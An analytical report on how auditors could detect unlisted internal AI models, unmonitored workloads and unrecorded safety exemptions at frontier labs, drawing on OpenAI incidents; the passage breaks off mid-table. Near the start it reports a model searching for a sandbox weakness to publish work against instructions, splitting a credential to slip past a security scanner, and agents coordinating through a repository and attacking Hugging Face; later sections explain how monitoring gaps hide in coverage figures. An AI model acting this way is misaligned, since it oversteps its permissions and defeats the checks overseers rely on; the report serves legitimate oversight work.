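In one evaluation, the model had to improve a method for training a small language model and post the results only to Slack, the company's chat system. The model instead followed the public benchmark's instructions, which were to post results on GitHub, a code-sharing site. It spent an hour looking for a weakness in its sandbox, the restricted environment meant to contain it, and then published its work.

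In another case, a security scanner blocked the model because it detected an access credential. The model split the credential into two disguised pieces and reassembled them later, so the whole credential never passed through the scanner. It told the user, and stated in its reasoning, that it was doing this to get around the scanner.

OpenAI paused access, built tests from the incidents, trained the model to remember instructions over longer sessions, and added a monitor that reviews whole sessions instead of single actions. When OpenAI then replayed a small set of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the missed ones low in severity. One missed action was a command that would have stopped every process the model had permission to stop on its machine if it had not timed out.

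Outsiders could have known some of this before July. About two months earlier, OpenAI had announced that an internal general-purpose model had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry, so outsiders knew the model existed and was powerful. The GitHub post was also public. OpenAI closed it quickly, but other participants had already seen it, and at least six later record entries cited it. Internal deployment can therefore leave more outside evidence than Kwon and Casper suggest.

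But that evidence would not have revealed the pause. Someone reading the GitHub post would have found a good training method and had no obvious reason to suspect that a model had broken out of a sandbox to publish it. OpenAI could have mentioned the episode in a confidential summary to California, but the public would not have seen that either. Even the July account doesn't date the pause and says only that access had resumed several weeks earlier.

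The account is also selective. OpenAI wrote that it had seen no serious circumvention of safeguards since restoring access, but did not mention that its agents had attacked Hugging Face a week earlier. It disclosed the attack the next day. The two statements may concern different models or kinds of use, but a reader on 20 July would have formed too favourable an impression of OpenAI's control over its internal agents.

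An auditor with access logs could have noticed the pause even if OpenAI had not reported it. Requests to the model would have stopped or dropped sharply on one day and resumed weeks later. Such a gap may have an ordinary cause, like a hardware fault, but it gives the auditor a date to ask about, which a release register would not.

### Inventories, computing records and access logs

An inventory of internal models is the most direct remedy and the quickest to read. Each entry could state the model's purpose, roughly how many people can use it, how long it works without supervision and what it must not do. Charnock and colleagues want developers to disclose all of this. But if every experimental variant needs an entry, staff will spend a lot of time documenting models that last only an afternoon, and will probably stop adding entries.

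To limit the list, Delaney and colleagues propose that a developer report on an internal system if it poses a higher risk than anything the developer has released, because it is more capable, has fewer safeguards, or comes from a new training method that makes misbehaviour harder to rule out. The developer would have to provide a full update within 14 days if changes significantly invalidated the existing safety case. For several similar models, it could report on only the riskiest if it explained why the argument covered the others.

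This would make the inventory manageable, but the developer would decide which models were similar. An auditor should therefore have a complete list of running endpoints to compare with the inventory, and examine some of the variants that the developer left out. OpenAI's long-horizon model would easily have qualified for the inventory, but the coding model that 300 people came to use might not have if its team considered each change too small to report.

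Computing records can trigger an assessment without relying on such judgements. Kwon and Casper suggest a limit on cumulative inference, the total computing a model has used to answer requests. Once a model passed the limit, the developer would have to assess it, whether or not anyone called its use a deployment. This rule would be hard to evade by relabelling and would have caught the coding model as its use grew. But it would miss a dangerous model that a few people used briefly, and it could require an assessment of a harmless model that sorts documents all day.

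An auditor can also use inference totals to look for missing entries. If a company's systems processed 50 trillion tokens for staff in a month and the listed models account for 48.5 trillion, the company has to explain the remaining 3%. This would take much less work than accounting for every chip.

At least one company already measures internal use in detail. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company's median researcher used $2,400 worth of coding agents a day in October, at the prices customers pay, while a researcher at the 90th percentile used $23,000 worth. OpenAI could hardly claim that tracking such use is impractical. But because heavy users consume nearly ten times as much as typical ones, a few people working with an unlisted model would not stand out in the totals. Unreleased models also have no customer price, so an auditor would have to ask whether OpenAI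 counted their use and, if so, how it valued it.

Access logs are better for finding small groups of users, because even one request can reveal a model. The auditor also needs logs of changes to instructions, tools and permissions, since employees can often alter an internal model's behaviour without retraining it. Keeping and reviewing these logs is expensive, and Kwon and Casper point out that regulators or auditors would need enough technical expertise to interpret them. Detailed logs would make sense for models that can change code, start training runs or reach sensitive data, with simpler ones for the rest.

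### What companies want to keep confidential

Companies have reasons to keep these records private. Charnock and colleagues note that a shift in computing towards internal use could reveal a new model to competitors long before its release and push them to speed up their own research. A malicious employee could use details of monitoring to avoid it, and a misbehaving model might also learn from those details if it gained access to the reports.

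They propose publishing broad summaries, delaying the release of sensitive details, and giving the rest to regulators or to outside experts under confidentiality agreements. They admit that this will not remove the reputational risk, because a regulator may find a company's practices alarming. That risk may give a company a strong motive to withhold information from an auditor, but it is a poor justification for doing so.

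In its November review of Anthropic, METR saw data on the company's model training, its computing and the results of unreleased models, but Infobae reports that before publication Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most useful. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that explaining exactly what was driving the acceleration would be commercially sensitive and could show others how to go faster.

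His argument supports withholding research methods from the public, but it is a much weaker reason to withhold the number of internal models, the dates when staff began using them, or the result of a check on whether the list of models was complete. A developer could publish those facts without explaining how it trained its models, although frequent updates might still reveal when it plans its next release.

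Internal auditors could inspect everything without any of it leaving the company. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* argues for an internal audit team that reports directly to the board, partly because outside assurance still largely excludes models in use before release. The team would need authority to search every research group's logs and computing records, including those of groups that do not consider their models deployed.

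## How do exemptions and skipped approvals stay out of the record?

A company may list all its internal models but fail to apply its safety rules to some of them. The auditor then finds a registered model with a valid approval and full logs, and has to notice that a review or a monitor is missing.

### How a coverage figure can hide a gap

Developers use software monitors to review their AI agents' activity and flag harmful behaviour. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) explains that running the best monitors on everything would be very expensive, so developers often apply cheap monitors broadly and keep stronger ones for riskier work. Some activity may be fully exempt, and the rules for assigning monitors may send risky activity to a weak one by mistake. METR's 2026 review at Anthropic also found traffic that was not monitored.

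Charnock and colleagues write that OpenAI reported less than 0.1% of traffic went unmonitored. That figure comes from a post about internal coding agents, and the traffic it covers probably did not include the cybersecurity evaluations behind the July attack on Hugging Face. The monitors that read the models' written reasoning did not run on those evaluations. OpenAI explained in its technical report on the attack that its monitoring had focused on coding by staff, not on research workloads such as training and evaluation.

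OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) already showed the scope of the monitoring in February. It described a system running over "all internal Codex usage using standard scaffolds". Codex is OpenAI's coding agent, and a scaffold is the software that connects a model to its tools. A reader who overlooked the words "using standard scaffolds" would have thought the coverage was much wider than it was.

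An example shows how much the denominator matters. Suppose that in one month a company's staff run 10 million coding sessions, of which monitors miss 5,000. The company also runs 1,200 cybersecurity evaluations with no monitoring.

| What the company counts | Unmonitored | Total | Unmonitored share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding sessions | 5,000 | 10,000,000 | 0.05% |
| Coding sessions and evaluations | 6,200 | 10,001,200 | 0.06% |
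| Evaluations | 1,200 | 1,200 | 100% |

It isn't enough for an auditor to ask whether the figure includes the evaluations, because including them barely changes it. Exempting a whole category from monitoring adds at most that category's share of all activity to the unmonitored share. A company could therefore truthfully report that less than 0.1% of its traffic is unmonitored while monitoring nothing in a category that accounts for 0.05% of it, even if that category is its most dangerous work.

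The unmonitored share also depends on whether it is measured in sessions or tokens. If a coding session uses 100,000 tokens and an evaluation uses 50 million, 5.7% of the same month's tokens are unmonitored. Counting sessions gives almost no weight to long autonomous runs, where an agent has the most time to do harm.

An auditor should therefore ask what share of sessions and what share of tokens are monitored for each type of activity, and what rules assign each type to a monitor. The list of types should come from a source outside the monitoring team, such as the compute scheduler.

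OpenAI has since extended its monitoring to training and evaluation of its frontier models, and aims to cover every workload in which a model has access to tools. It says its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is plausible, but OpenAI made the estimate itself and already knew what the agents had done.

### Exemptions that someone wrote down

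A missing check can have several explanations, and each leaves something different in the files.

| What happened | What the auditor finds | Question to ask |
|---|---|---|
| Someone granted a written waiver | The waiver, perhaps with a reason and an end date | Is the activity still within the waiver's terms? |
| The rule's wording left the case out | A complete file with no sign of an exception | Who decided that the rule did not apply, and when? |
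| Someone said that no review was necessary | A closed ticket, or nothing where the review should be | Who told you to go ahead, and what did they know? |
| Someone changed a system without asking | A difference between two versions of the system | Who reviewed this difference? |

Written waivers are the easiest to audit. For the July evaluations, OpenAI deliberately left off the classifiers that normally stop its models from doing high-risk cyber work, to measure what the models could do without restrictions. An auditor would find that choice in the evaluation's settings and would probably accept the reason. The auditor would learn more by asking which other safeguards the approver was relying on, because an approver who assumed that monitors were reading the agents' reasoning would have been wrong.

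Some waivers apply to customers. OpenAI launched its Trusted Access for Cyber programme with GPT-5.3-Codex. Under the programme, users who frequently need high-risk security functions must verify their identity to keep access to them. Members can use the model for authorised attacks on a client's systems or to take malware apart, but may lose access if they often ask for help with harmful actions. Because OpenAI published these terms, an auditor can check whether a sample of members passed verification and whether the accounts that use the functions most heavily belong to the programme.

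A company may also record that it accepted a known weakness. Before the same launch, outside testers spent 1,375 hours looking for universal jailbreaks, methods that defeat a safeguard across a whole set of forbidden requests. They found six that worked completely. OpenAI decided that these did not need to delay the launch, citing the nature of the jailbreaks and its other safeguards, and promised to fix them. The public record includes the decision and a general reason for it, but not a deadline for the fixes or the name of whoever made the decision. An auditor could ask who accepted the risk and whether the fixes were made.

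### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

GPT-5.3-Codex, released in February 2026, was the first model OpenAI treated as High risk in cybersecurity. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework links that level to safeguards against a model that deceives its developers, sabotages safety research or hides its abilities. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, complained that OpenAI appeared to have released the model without these safeguards, in breach of California's SB 53.

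OpenAI replied that the safeguards were not required. In the system card, it wrote that it had "recently realized" the framework's wording was ambiguous and could seem to require them for any internal deployment of a model with High cyber capability. OpenAI wrote that it had meant to require them only when that capability is combined with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. In *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026), a spokesperson said that the model had not shown such autonomy in proxy tests and that internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed this.

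Nathan Calvin, general counsel at the advocacy group Encode, answered that the documents did not look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI could not prove the model lacked autonomy, because a less advanced predecessor had already led global benchmarks for completing tasks alone. It added that if the rules were unclear, OpenAI should have clarified them before the release.

The two disagreements here are about what the rule meant and what the model could do. On the rule's meaning, OpenAI's admission that a reader could reasonably understand the text as its critics did helps their case. The forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* also interprets the text as probably requiring such safeguards, at least for large-scale internal use. Neither source proves what the rule's drafters intended.

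The evidence on autonomy is limited. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no robust tests for autonomy and relied on substitutes such as TerminalBench, a benchmark of computer tasks. In the same document, it reported that the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation saw the model still making progress on difficult cyber tasks after tens of hours and at least 50 million tokens. Human experts took part in that work, so it doesn't show that the model could have managed alone, but it is a reason to doubt that the model was far from the threshold.

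OpenAI also treated uncertainty about cyber capability differently from uncertainty about autonomy. It had no definitive evidence that the model had reached High cyber capability, but it applied the High safeguards because it could not rule this out. On autonomy, it took the lack of evidence as a reason not to apply safeguards. Equal caution would have required them. OpenAI could not have met that requirement with its existing monitoring, which reviewed activity only afterwards and which it described as inadequate for that purpose, so the launch depended on how the company interpreted one sentence.

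An auditor would have found nothing missing from the file. It would have contained test results, the advisory group's judgement and a published system card, but no waiver, because under OpenAI's interpretation of the text there was nothing to waive. A reviewer who got the list of controls from OpenAI's staff would have passed the launch, but one who drew up the list from the text alone might have failed it.

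The best next step would be to find the earliest dated document that contains the narrower reading. If the advisory group's minutes from 2025 already include autonomy as a condition, OpenAI's account is much stronger. If the condition first appears after staff learned that the model would count as High, the company in effect granted itself an exemption and called it a clarification. Earlier launches offer no precedent, because no earlier model had reached High in cybersecurity.

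The California Attorney General's office told Nolan that it could not confirm or deny an investigation. OpenAI published its interpretation on the day of the launch, so outsiders could argue about it. If the company had kept it in an internal memo, critics would probably have learned only that the safeguards were absent.

A similar argument followed the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI's framework requires certain safeguards to be in place before development can continue on a model that reaches Critical, the level above High. Calvin told Fortune (2026) that the internal model involved seemed to meet the Critical criteria for cybersecurity, and he asked whether OpenAI disputed this. Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, thought the models reached that level on a plain reading.

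A rule can also miss a case when a safeguard applies only after the company has classified a model, because staff may not classify a research prototype that they never intend to release. An auditor should therefore ask for the date and result of every internal model's classification, and treat a missing record as a finding. Without that record, the auditor cannot tell whether the company judged the model to be below the threshold or never considered it.

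### A decision not to stop

On 27 June, two weeks before the attack, a security tool at OpenAI flagged unusual activity in the research network. Staff traced the activity to the hacking evaluation and saw that agents were using a software repository as a message board. According to OpenAI, the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the evaluation.

The agents carried on, and late on 4 July their activity made the repository unavailable. The next day, staff found that someone or something had gained administrator-level control of it. Staff rebuilt the repository, and the cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July. OpenAI says that the leaders in charge of incident detection and response were not aware of the message board or its significance at the time, although responders had seen it more than a week earlier.

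Even if the on-call staff recorded their advice in a ticket, it would show an alert, an explanation and a closure, which an auditor might take as routine. The auditor would learn little about whether the staff thought the agents' cooperation was important, or whether they had the authority to stop the run. OpenAI's account is also the only detailed one, because the outside investigators had agreed not to assess the company's safeguards.

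An auditor could ask each person on call, and whoever allowed the evaluations to resume, what they knew, whom they told and what would have changed their minds. If the answers show that responders knew about the message board but the people who approved the restart did not, the auditor has found the fault without having to decide whether the original advice was reasonable.

OpenAI's new procedure should leave better evidence. When a monitor pages the safety, security and research teams, they have 30 minutes to establish that the alert is false. If they cannot, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. Previously, staff could let a run continue by not intervening, which might leave no record. Now they need to conclude that the alert is false before letting the run continue, and an auditor can ask to see that conclusion. OpenAI also plans to specify who may approve a restart.

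Many exemptions never involve an alert. For example, a researcher might ask whether a retrained model needs a new evaluation, and a manager might say in the corridor that it doesn't. To find such cases, the auditor can start from the events that should have led to a review. Suppose the training logs contain 240 new model versions for the year. The files contain reviews for 180 of them and written waivers for 25, so 35 have neither. Some of the 35 were probably too minor to need a review. For the others, the auditor can ask the person who started each training run how they knew they could proceed.

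This test depends on the company having defined which versions need a review. If the rule applies to "significant" changes, the person who made a change usually decides whether it was significant. The auditor can ask a second expert to judge a sample of the 35 without seeing the first person's answer, and then examine any disagreements.

### Changes that nobody reviewed

Staff can also weaken a safeguard without anyone granting an exemption. According to Charnock and colleagues, Anthropic disclosed that it occasionally updates the filters in its monitoring system without measuring the effect on recall, the share of harmful behaviour that the system catches. Anthropic had also not extensively evaluated the later stages, in which software summarises flagged activity and people review it.

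A filter that discards false alarms saves reviewers a lot of time, but it can also discard real alarms. Suppose a monitor flags 80% of harmful sessions and the filter passes on 90% of those, so reviewers see 72% of the harmful sessions. If an engineer adjusts the filter and it passes on only 60%, reviewers see 48%. The monitor still scores 80% when the company tests it alone, so a report that gives only that score would show no change.

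The files would probably contain the engineer's change, with a date and perhaps a colleague's approval of the code. They would not contain a test of its effect on safety, or any note that one was missing. An auditor can compare the system's settings on the first and last days of the period, list the differences, and ask who checked how each one affected detection. The auditor should also check the version history, because comparing only those two days would miss a setting that someone changed in March and restored in May.

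An auditor who reads changes one at a time may miss security gaps. OpenAI warns that these can result from several seemingly unrelated changes over days or weeks, each of which may look harmless to its reviewer. The auditor should therefore also test the running system, for example by sending known samples of agent activity through the live monitoring and checking that each reaches a reviewer. This would expose a gap even if nobody had noticed the change that caused it. Charnock and colleagues propose a similar test for coverage.

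### What an exemption register would need to contain

An exemption register would collect in one place the waivers that companies now keep in settings, emails and launch documents. To be useful, it has to record more than the fact that somebody agreed. An entry for the July evaluations could have looked like this, with invented details where OpenAI has not published any:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
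| Safeguard | Cybersecurity classifiers |
| Exempt activity | ExploitGym runs of two models, with the digest of each weights file |
| Reason | The classifiers would prevent a full measurement of cyber capability |
| Approver | A named manager with no stake in the evaluation's results |
| Safeguards that remain | Network isolation; monitoring of the agents' reasoning |
| Latest test of those safeguards | Date and result for each |
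| Expiry | The end of the evaluation, or 31 July at the latest |
| Grounds for cancelling | Any agent gaining access outside its sandbox |
| Use so far | Number of runs and tokens |

The field for the latest test might have made the most difference, because anyone who tried to fill it in for the reasoning monitors would have discovered that the monitors did not run on these evaluations. The grounds for cancelling would have given the on-call staff a rule to apply on 27 June, if whoever wrote the entry had foreseen that danger.

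Exemptions need expiry dates because temporary ones tend to outlast their purpose. The auditor should count how often the company has renewed each exemption and check whether anyone looked at new evidence before renewing it. With a record of use, the auditor could see whether an exemption for a small experiment had grown to cover thousands of runs. The auditor also needs to search the register of exemptions by activity, since two exemptions that are reasonable separately may together leave a model with no effective safeguard.

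An auditor can test a register of exemptions, like a register of models, for both inaccurate and missing entries. To find missing entries, the auditor lists every place where a classifier, monitor or access limit is turned off and compares that list with the register. This works only for safeguards that software controls, since no setting shows that a committee skipped a discussion.

Even a carefully kept register lists only the exemptions that someone recognised as such. OpenAI's staff would have recorded the missing classifiers, because they had switched them off on purpose. They would have had no reason to record the missing reasoning monitors, because the monitoring programme had concentrated on coding. For GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI maintained that the safeguards were not required, so its staff would not have recorded an exemption there either. An engineer who adjusts a filter would probably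 consider it maintenance and not record it.

Companies can reduce this problem by writing broad rules with explicit exceptions. An unmonitored evaluation needs no exemption from a rule that monitors must cover internal coding, but it is a gap that someone must explain under OpenAI's new goal of covering every workload with access to tools. However, a broad rule produces many more exceptions, and approvers who see dozens a week may stop reading them.

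A company could also require staff to record why a rule does not apply. For each type of activity and each safeguard, staff would enter "applies", "exempt" or "not applicable", and add a name and a reason if they chose either of the last two. With 40 types of activity and ten safeguards, there would be 400 entries, which is manageable if staff update only those that change. An auditor could then question the "not applicable" entries, including any that rest on a disputed reading of the rules, and follow up the blanks. The record would still omit any activity that nobody thought to list, such as a new research tool whose users do not regard it as an agent.

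## What do interviews, whistleblowers and private messages add?

Staff who use a research tool know about it even if no register lists it, and at least two people usually know about a spoken waiver. An investigator can question them, wait for one of them to come forward, or read the messages they sent at the time.

What insiders know can change how an auditor judges a failure. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) describes a letter that 20 House Democrats sent to OpenAI on 29 October. According to the letter, two employees had warned executives, months before the attack on Hugging Face, that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives reportedly replied that the tests had to move fast for the models to ship on time. The lawmakers added that OpenAI had not mentioned the warnings when it answered an earlier letter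 in August.

OpenAI's technical report confirms that its monitors did not cover the evaluations, which supports the substance of the warning. The evidence for the executives' reply is weaker, because the letter's source for it is The New York Times. But if that account is right, managers knew the monitors were missing and had accepted the risk.

### Choosing whom to interview

An auditor can use the records to identify witnesses, such as the person who started a job, the people on call at the time, or whoever used the account that switched off a monitor. The auditor can ask each witness who else would know, and should also interview former staff and contractors. Former staff may have signed non-disparagement terms (promises not to criticise the company), so the auditor should read the standard exit agreement and ask the company to waive those terms in writing for the review.

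If the auditor doesn't know which event to ask about, selecting interviewees at random helps. Suppose 20 of a company's 400 researchers know about an unregistered model. If the auditor interviews 15 researchers at random, there is a 46% chance that none of the 15 knows about it. With 30 interviews, the chance falls to 20%. But if the company supplies a list of approved interviewees that leaves out those 20, the auditor won't reach any of them, however many interviews take place.

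In November 2026, OpenAI announced assessments by four outside organisations, under terms that give it considerable control over which employees they can speak to. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI will select the staff who may speak to one assessor, Apollo Research, and that another, Transluce, may speak only to researchers OpenAI has approved. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if an employee who is not on the list approaches Apollo's team, the assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. OpenAI responded that assessors can ask to speak to other employees.

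Assessors can use a company's list of approved staff to find someone who can explain a training run, but the list is a poor way to learn what the company has left out. An employee with unwelcome information would have to reveal themselves to their employer first. Assessors could reduce this problem by choosing some interviewees themselves and publishing how many of their requests the company refused.

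### Asking separately about one event

Suppose a monitor stopped reviewing one group's agents for 19 days in May, and the files contain no waiver. The auditor interviews the engineer who changed the setting, the group's manager and a colleague on the monitoring team. The interviews are best held on the same day, before the three can compare answers, and without a manager or company lawyer in the room.

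The auditor begins with an open question, such as what happened to the monitoring in May, and lets the witness finish. The auditor then asks who was present and what each person said. The auditor shows the logs only at the end, because a witness who has seen them may adjust their memory to match the dates.

| | Who agreed to it? | For how long? |
|---|---|---|
| Engineer | The manager, aloud | "A few days" |
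| Manager | "I did, for one test" | One night |
| Colleague | The manager, according to the engineer | Unsure |
| Logs | No entry | 19 days |

The logs show how long the monitor was off and that the engineer's estimate was wrong. Such errors are common, since people tend to remember what happened better than how long it lasted. The engineer and the manager agree that the manager gave permission without any paperwork, and the manager had a reason to deny it, so the auditor can report a spoken waiver with some confidence. How far the waiver extended is still in dispute, and the colleague can't help resolve this because they know only what the engineer told them.

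Agreement between witnesses is weaker evidence if they have already discussed the event or read the company's own account of it. Personal motives can also bias what witnesses say, since employees may own shares in the company or want to protect a friend, and former employees may hold a grudge. An auditor can't remove these motives, but can ask for details that are easy to check, such as a room, a date or a message sent just afterwards.

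What an interview reveals may never be published, even if it is convincing. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes Apollo's terms, under which Apollo cannot publish information from discussions with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. Independent proof of a spoken waiver tends to be missing, so OpenAI would decide whether the public hears of it. If OpenAI declines to attest, however, Apollo may disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls such permissions "meta-transparency" rights and an essential part of the agreement.

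### Whom California's whistleblower rules protect

A whistleblower can tell an auditor about an event the auditor would never have thought to ask about. Even a short tip may contain a code name or a date the auditor can look up in the logs. But whistleblowers may lose their jobs, so legal protection affects how much auditors and regulators hear.

California's SB 53 bars developers of the most advanced models from punishing certain employees for certain disclosures, or from using a contract or policy to prevent those disclosures. The protection covers employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They must have reasonable cause to believe that the developer has broken the act, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. The act reserves that term for large-scale harm, such as an incident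 that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage.

| Disclosure | Does SB 53 protect it? |
|---|---|
| A safety researcher tells the state Attorney General that the company violated its published framework | Yes |
| The researcher tells a manager, or a covered colleague with authority to investigate | Yes |
| The researcher tells an outside evaluator or a journalist | No, neither is on the act's list of recipients |
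| A contractor tells the Attorney General | No, the act covers only employees |
| The researcher reports a broken promise that was never in the framework | Only if it also involves a catastrophic danger or another breach of the act |

These provisions also don't cover engineers or salespeople whose jobs don't involve handling safety risks. California's general whistleblower law may still protect them if they report a suspected legal violation to the government or a manager. But breaking a spoken promise is often legal, so the people best placed to reveal informal commitments may have little protection.

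If a covered employee sues and shows that a protected disclosure contributed to their punishment, the developer has to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have punished them anyway for legitimate, independent reasons. The employee still has to go through a lawsuit, perhaps without a salary.

Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to whoever made a report, and inform officers and directors every quarter. An auditor could check a sample of these reports, with identifying details removed, against the incident register to see whether they led to an investigation. If the channel received no reports, it would be hard to tell whether staff had nothing to report or didn't trust it.

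### The dismissals at OpenAI

On 1 October 2026, OpenAI said it had fired three researchers for mishandling sensitive information "outside established company procedures", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info*. They were Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for the outside investigation of the attack on Hugging Face, and Balesni had also worked on the case.

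The dismissals followed a leak inquiry. On 1 September, the news site The Information had published a story about the design of OpenAI's Astra model. Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a reprint of a Wall Street Journal report, reports that the company's security team asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones. Some of the researchers had turned on disappearing messages on Signal, an encrypted messaging app, in their chats with Ryan Greenblatt, one of the outside investigators. Greenblatt denies leaking anything to The Information, and the three deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside the company.

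Two of the three linked their dismissals to their contact with evaluators. In a post quoted in KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), Balesni wrote that OpenAI accused him on his exit call of "speaking too much to third party safety organizations". In a post reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Korbak wrote that the company objected to how he had communicated with METR but gave him no details and put nothing in writing. He added that talking to METR was his job. OpenAI has repeatedly denied that it fired anyone for raising safety concerns.

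Korbak's and OpenAI's accounts of the immediate reason for his dismissal both concern how he communicated with outsiders. Korbak told the Journal that OpenAI had complained of "unsanctioned channels", and a spokeswoman said that the company had not approved Signal, although its use was not the only reason for the firings. The accounts differ on whether he broke a rule and whether the rule was the real motive. Korbak believes that OpenAI fired him because he had warned that it was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think.

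Wang said that OpenAI accused her of repeatedly accessing an executive's email. By her account, she had asked the company almost a year earlier to remove that access, then opened one sensitive message by mistake and reported it immediately. The spokeswoman said that OpenAI had no problem with the access itself, so it is unclear what the company objected to.

In an open letter, the three wrote that they had acted "within the working norms of the time" and had coordinated with board members and senior executives about their outside contacts, according to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*. Balesni also said that OpenAI had authorised him to discuss a safety proposal with Greenblatt. An investigator could test these claims of informal permission by asking the executives and board members separately what they had approved, then comparing their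 answers with emails and the written policy in force that summer. The investigator could also check whether other employees had used Signal with outsiders and, if so, how OpenAI treated them.

Because the messages have vanished, neither OpenAI nor the researchers can use them to show whether company secrets were leaked. Korbak called disappearing messages a basic security practice in Silicon Valley, so using them is weak evidence of wrongdoing by itself. A similar dispute arose in 2024, when OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner over an alleged leak. According to the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*, he said he had shared only a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers.

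### Whether staff will still talk

In a post quoted by CNBC (2026), Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their phones for messages to outsiders. Wang feared that employees would be too scared to tell auditors what was going on, according to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*. OpenAI disputed Balesni's description. This evidence is second-hand and comes from people in a dispute with the company. But even if OpenAI had good grounds for the dismissals, a cautious employee could not tell from its public explanations which conversations were safe.

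A written rule on what employees may share with auditors would help. Anthropic has told its employees to share information with METR except in listed categories, such as the designs of its models. An employee can follow that rule without guessing, and an auditor can report any case in which the company punished someone who had followed it.

Auditors can also protect people who answer sensitive questions by using a method called randomised response. For example, an auditor asks a random sample of 300 staff whether they know of anyone waiving a safety rule without recording it. Each person secretly rolls a die. Those who roll a one or a two answer "yes" whatever the truth is, and the others answer honestly. About 100 people should answer "yes" because of the die. If 120 people answer "yes" in total, about 20 of them come from the 200 or so who answered honestly, so about 10% of staff know of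 such a waiver.

The 95% range for that estimate is wide, roughly 2% to 18%, and some people may not trust the die. The survey also can't identify the waiver. But the auditor could use it to judge whether a series of uneventful interviews is believable, and nobody could treat one person's "yes" as an accusation.

### Messages outside the company's systems

One advantage of messages over interviews is that people wrote them before they knew what an investigator would ask. A message sent on the day of a waiver can show what the manager permitted, while an interview six months later depends on what the manager remembers and is willing to admit. But Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, was quoted by Boise State Public Radio as saying that nobody has access to OpenAI's internal Slack messages under the company's new assessments.

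Auditors with access to Slack would not see what staff write on their own phones. In September 2022, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) announced that 16 Wall Street firms would pay more than $1.1 billion in penalties because their staff had discussed business in text messages on personal devices and the firms had not kept the messages. To find out how common this was, the firms tested the completeness of their archives by collecting messages from the phones of a sample of bankers and traders, some of them senior.

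The SEC could impose these penalties without proving that the missing messages concealed fraud, because securities rules require firms to keep business communications. SB 53 has no comparable requirement to keep staff messages. A developer may have good security reasons to delete them, and although doing so makes an audit harder, it usually isn't a violation.

Once a company can expect a lawsuit, US courts require it to preserve relevant evidence. Google let employees who were under this duty decide which internal chats to save, and chats with the history setting turned off were deleted after 24 hours. In March 2023, Judge James Donato, who was hearing antitrust claims about Google's app store, found that the company had intended to keep chat evidence out of the case. That December, he told the jury in Epic Games' part of the litigation that it could infer that the lost chats would have hurt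 Google.

The consequences were milder in the government's case about Google's search business. In August 2024, Judge Amit Mehta criticised the company's failure to save chats but declined to punish it, since a penalty would not have changed his findings on liability. Missing messages don't automatically decide a case. A court looks at when the duty to preserve them began, what the company did to meet it and whether other evidence can replace them.

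### What a court or regulator can demand

A judge can issue a preservation order, which forbids a party from deleting specified material. In May 2025, the court hearing The New York Times' copyright case against OpenAI ordered the company to keep ChatGPT output logs that it would otherwise have deleted. The duty to keep new logs ended that September. The order covered customers' conversations rather than messages among staff, but it interrupted OpenAI's routine deletion, which a private auditor could not have done without the company's consent.

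A regulator or a party to a lawsuit can obtain existing evidence with a subpoena, a legal demand for documents or testimony. Witnesses can be prosecuted for knowingly lying under oath, but they may still forget. Companies can object to demands or withhold their lawyers' advice as privileged. In Musk's case against OpenAI, emails and sworn testimony did not settle what the founders had promised one another.

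California's investigation of OpenAI is more like a safety audit. State Attorney General Rob Bonta opened it in September 2026, served an investigative subpoena later that month and sued on 16 November, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026). The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI answered with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications. If that list is complete, the state had received no internal messages after almost two months.

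The complaint states that during the inquiry OpenAI admitted to the Attorney General's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, though it allegedly refused to give details of all the incidents. No court has tested these allegations. OpenAI's spokesman said the company had engaged constructively with the office and would continue to do so, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). If the case proceeds, the state can demand internal documents and question OpenAI's staff under oath.

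The House Democrats have less power because individual members cannot compel a reply, although a congressional committee can issue subpoenas. The Democrats asked OpenAI 11 sets of questions, including what the three researchers had shared and whether the company had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns, and requested answers by 13 November.

A private auditor has to obtain by contract what a court can order:

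| Evidence | Court or regulator | Private auditor |
|---|---|---|
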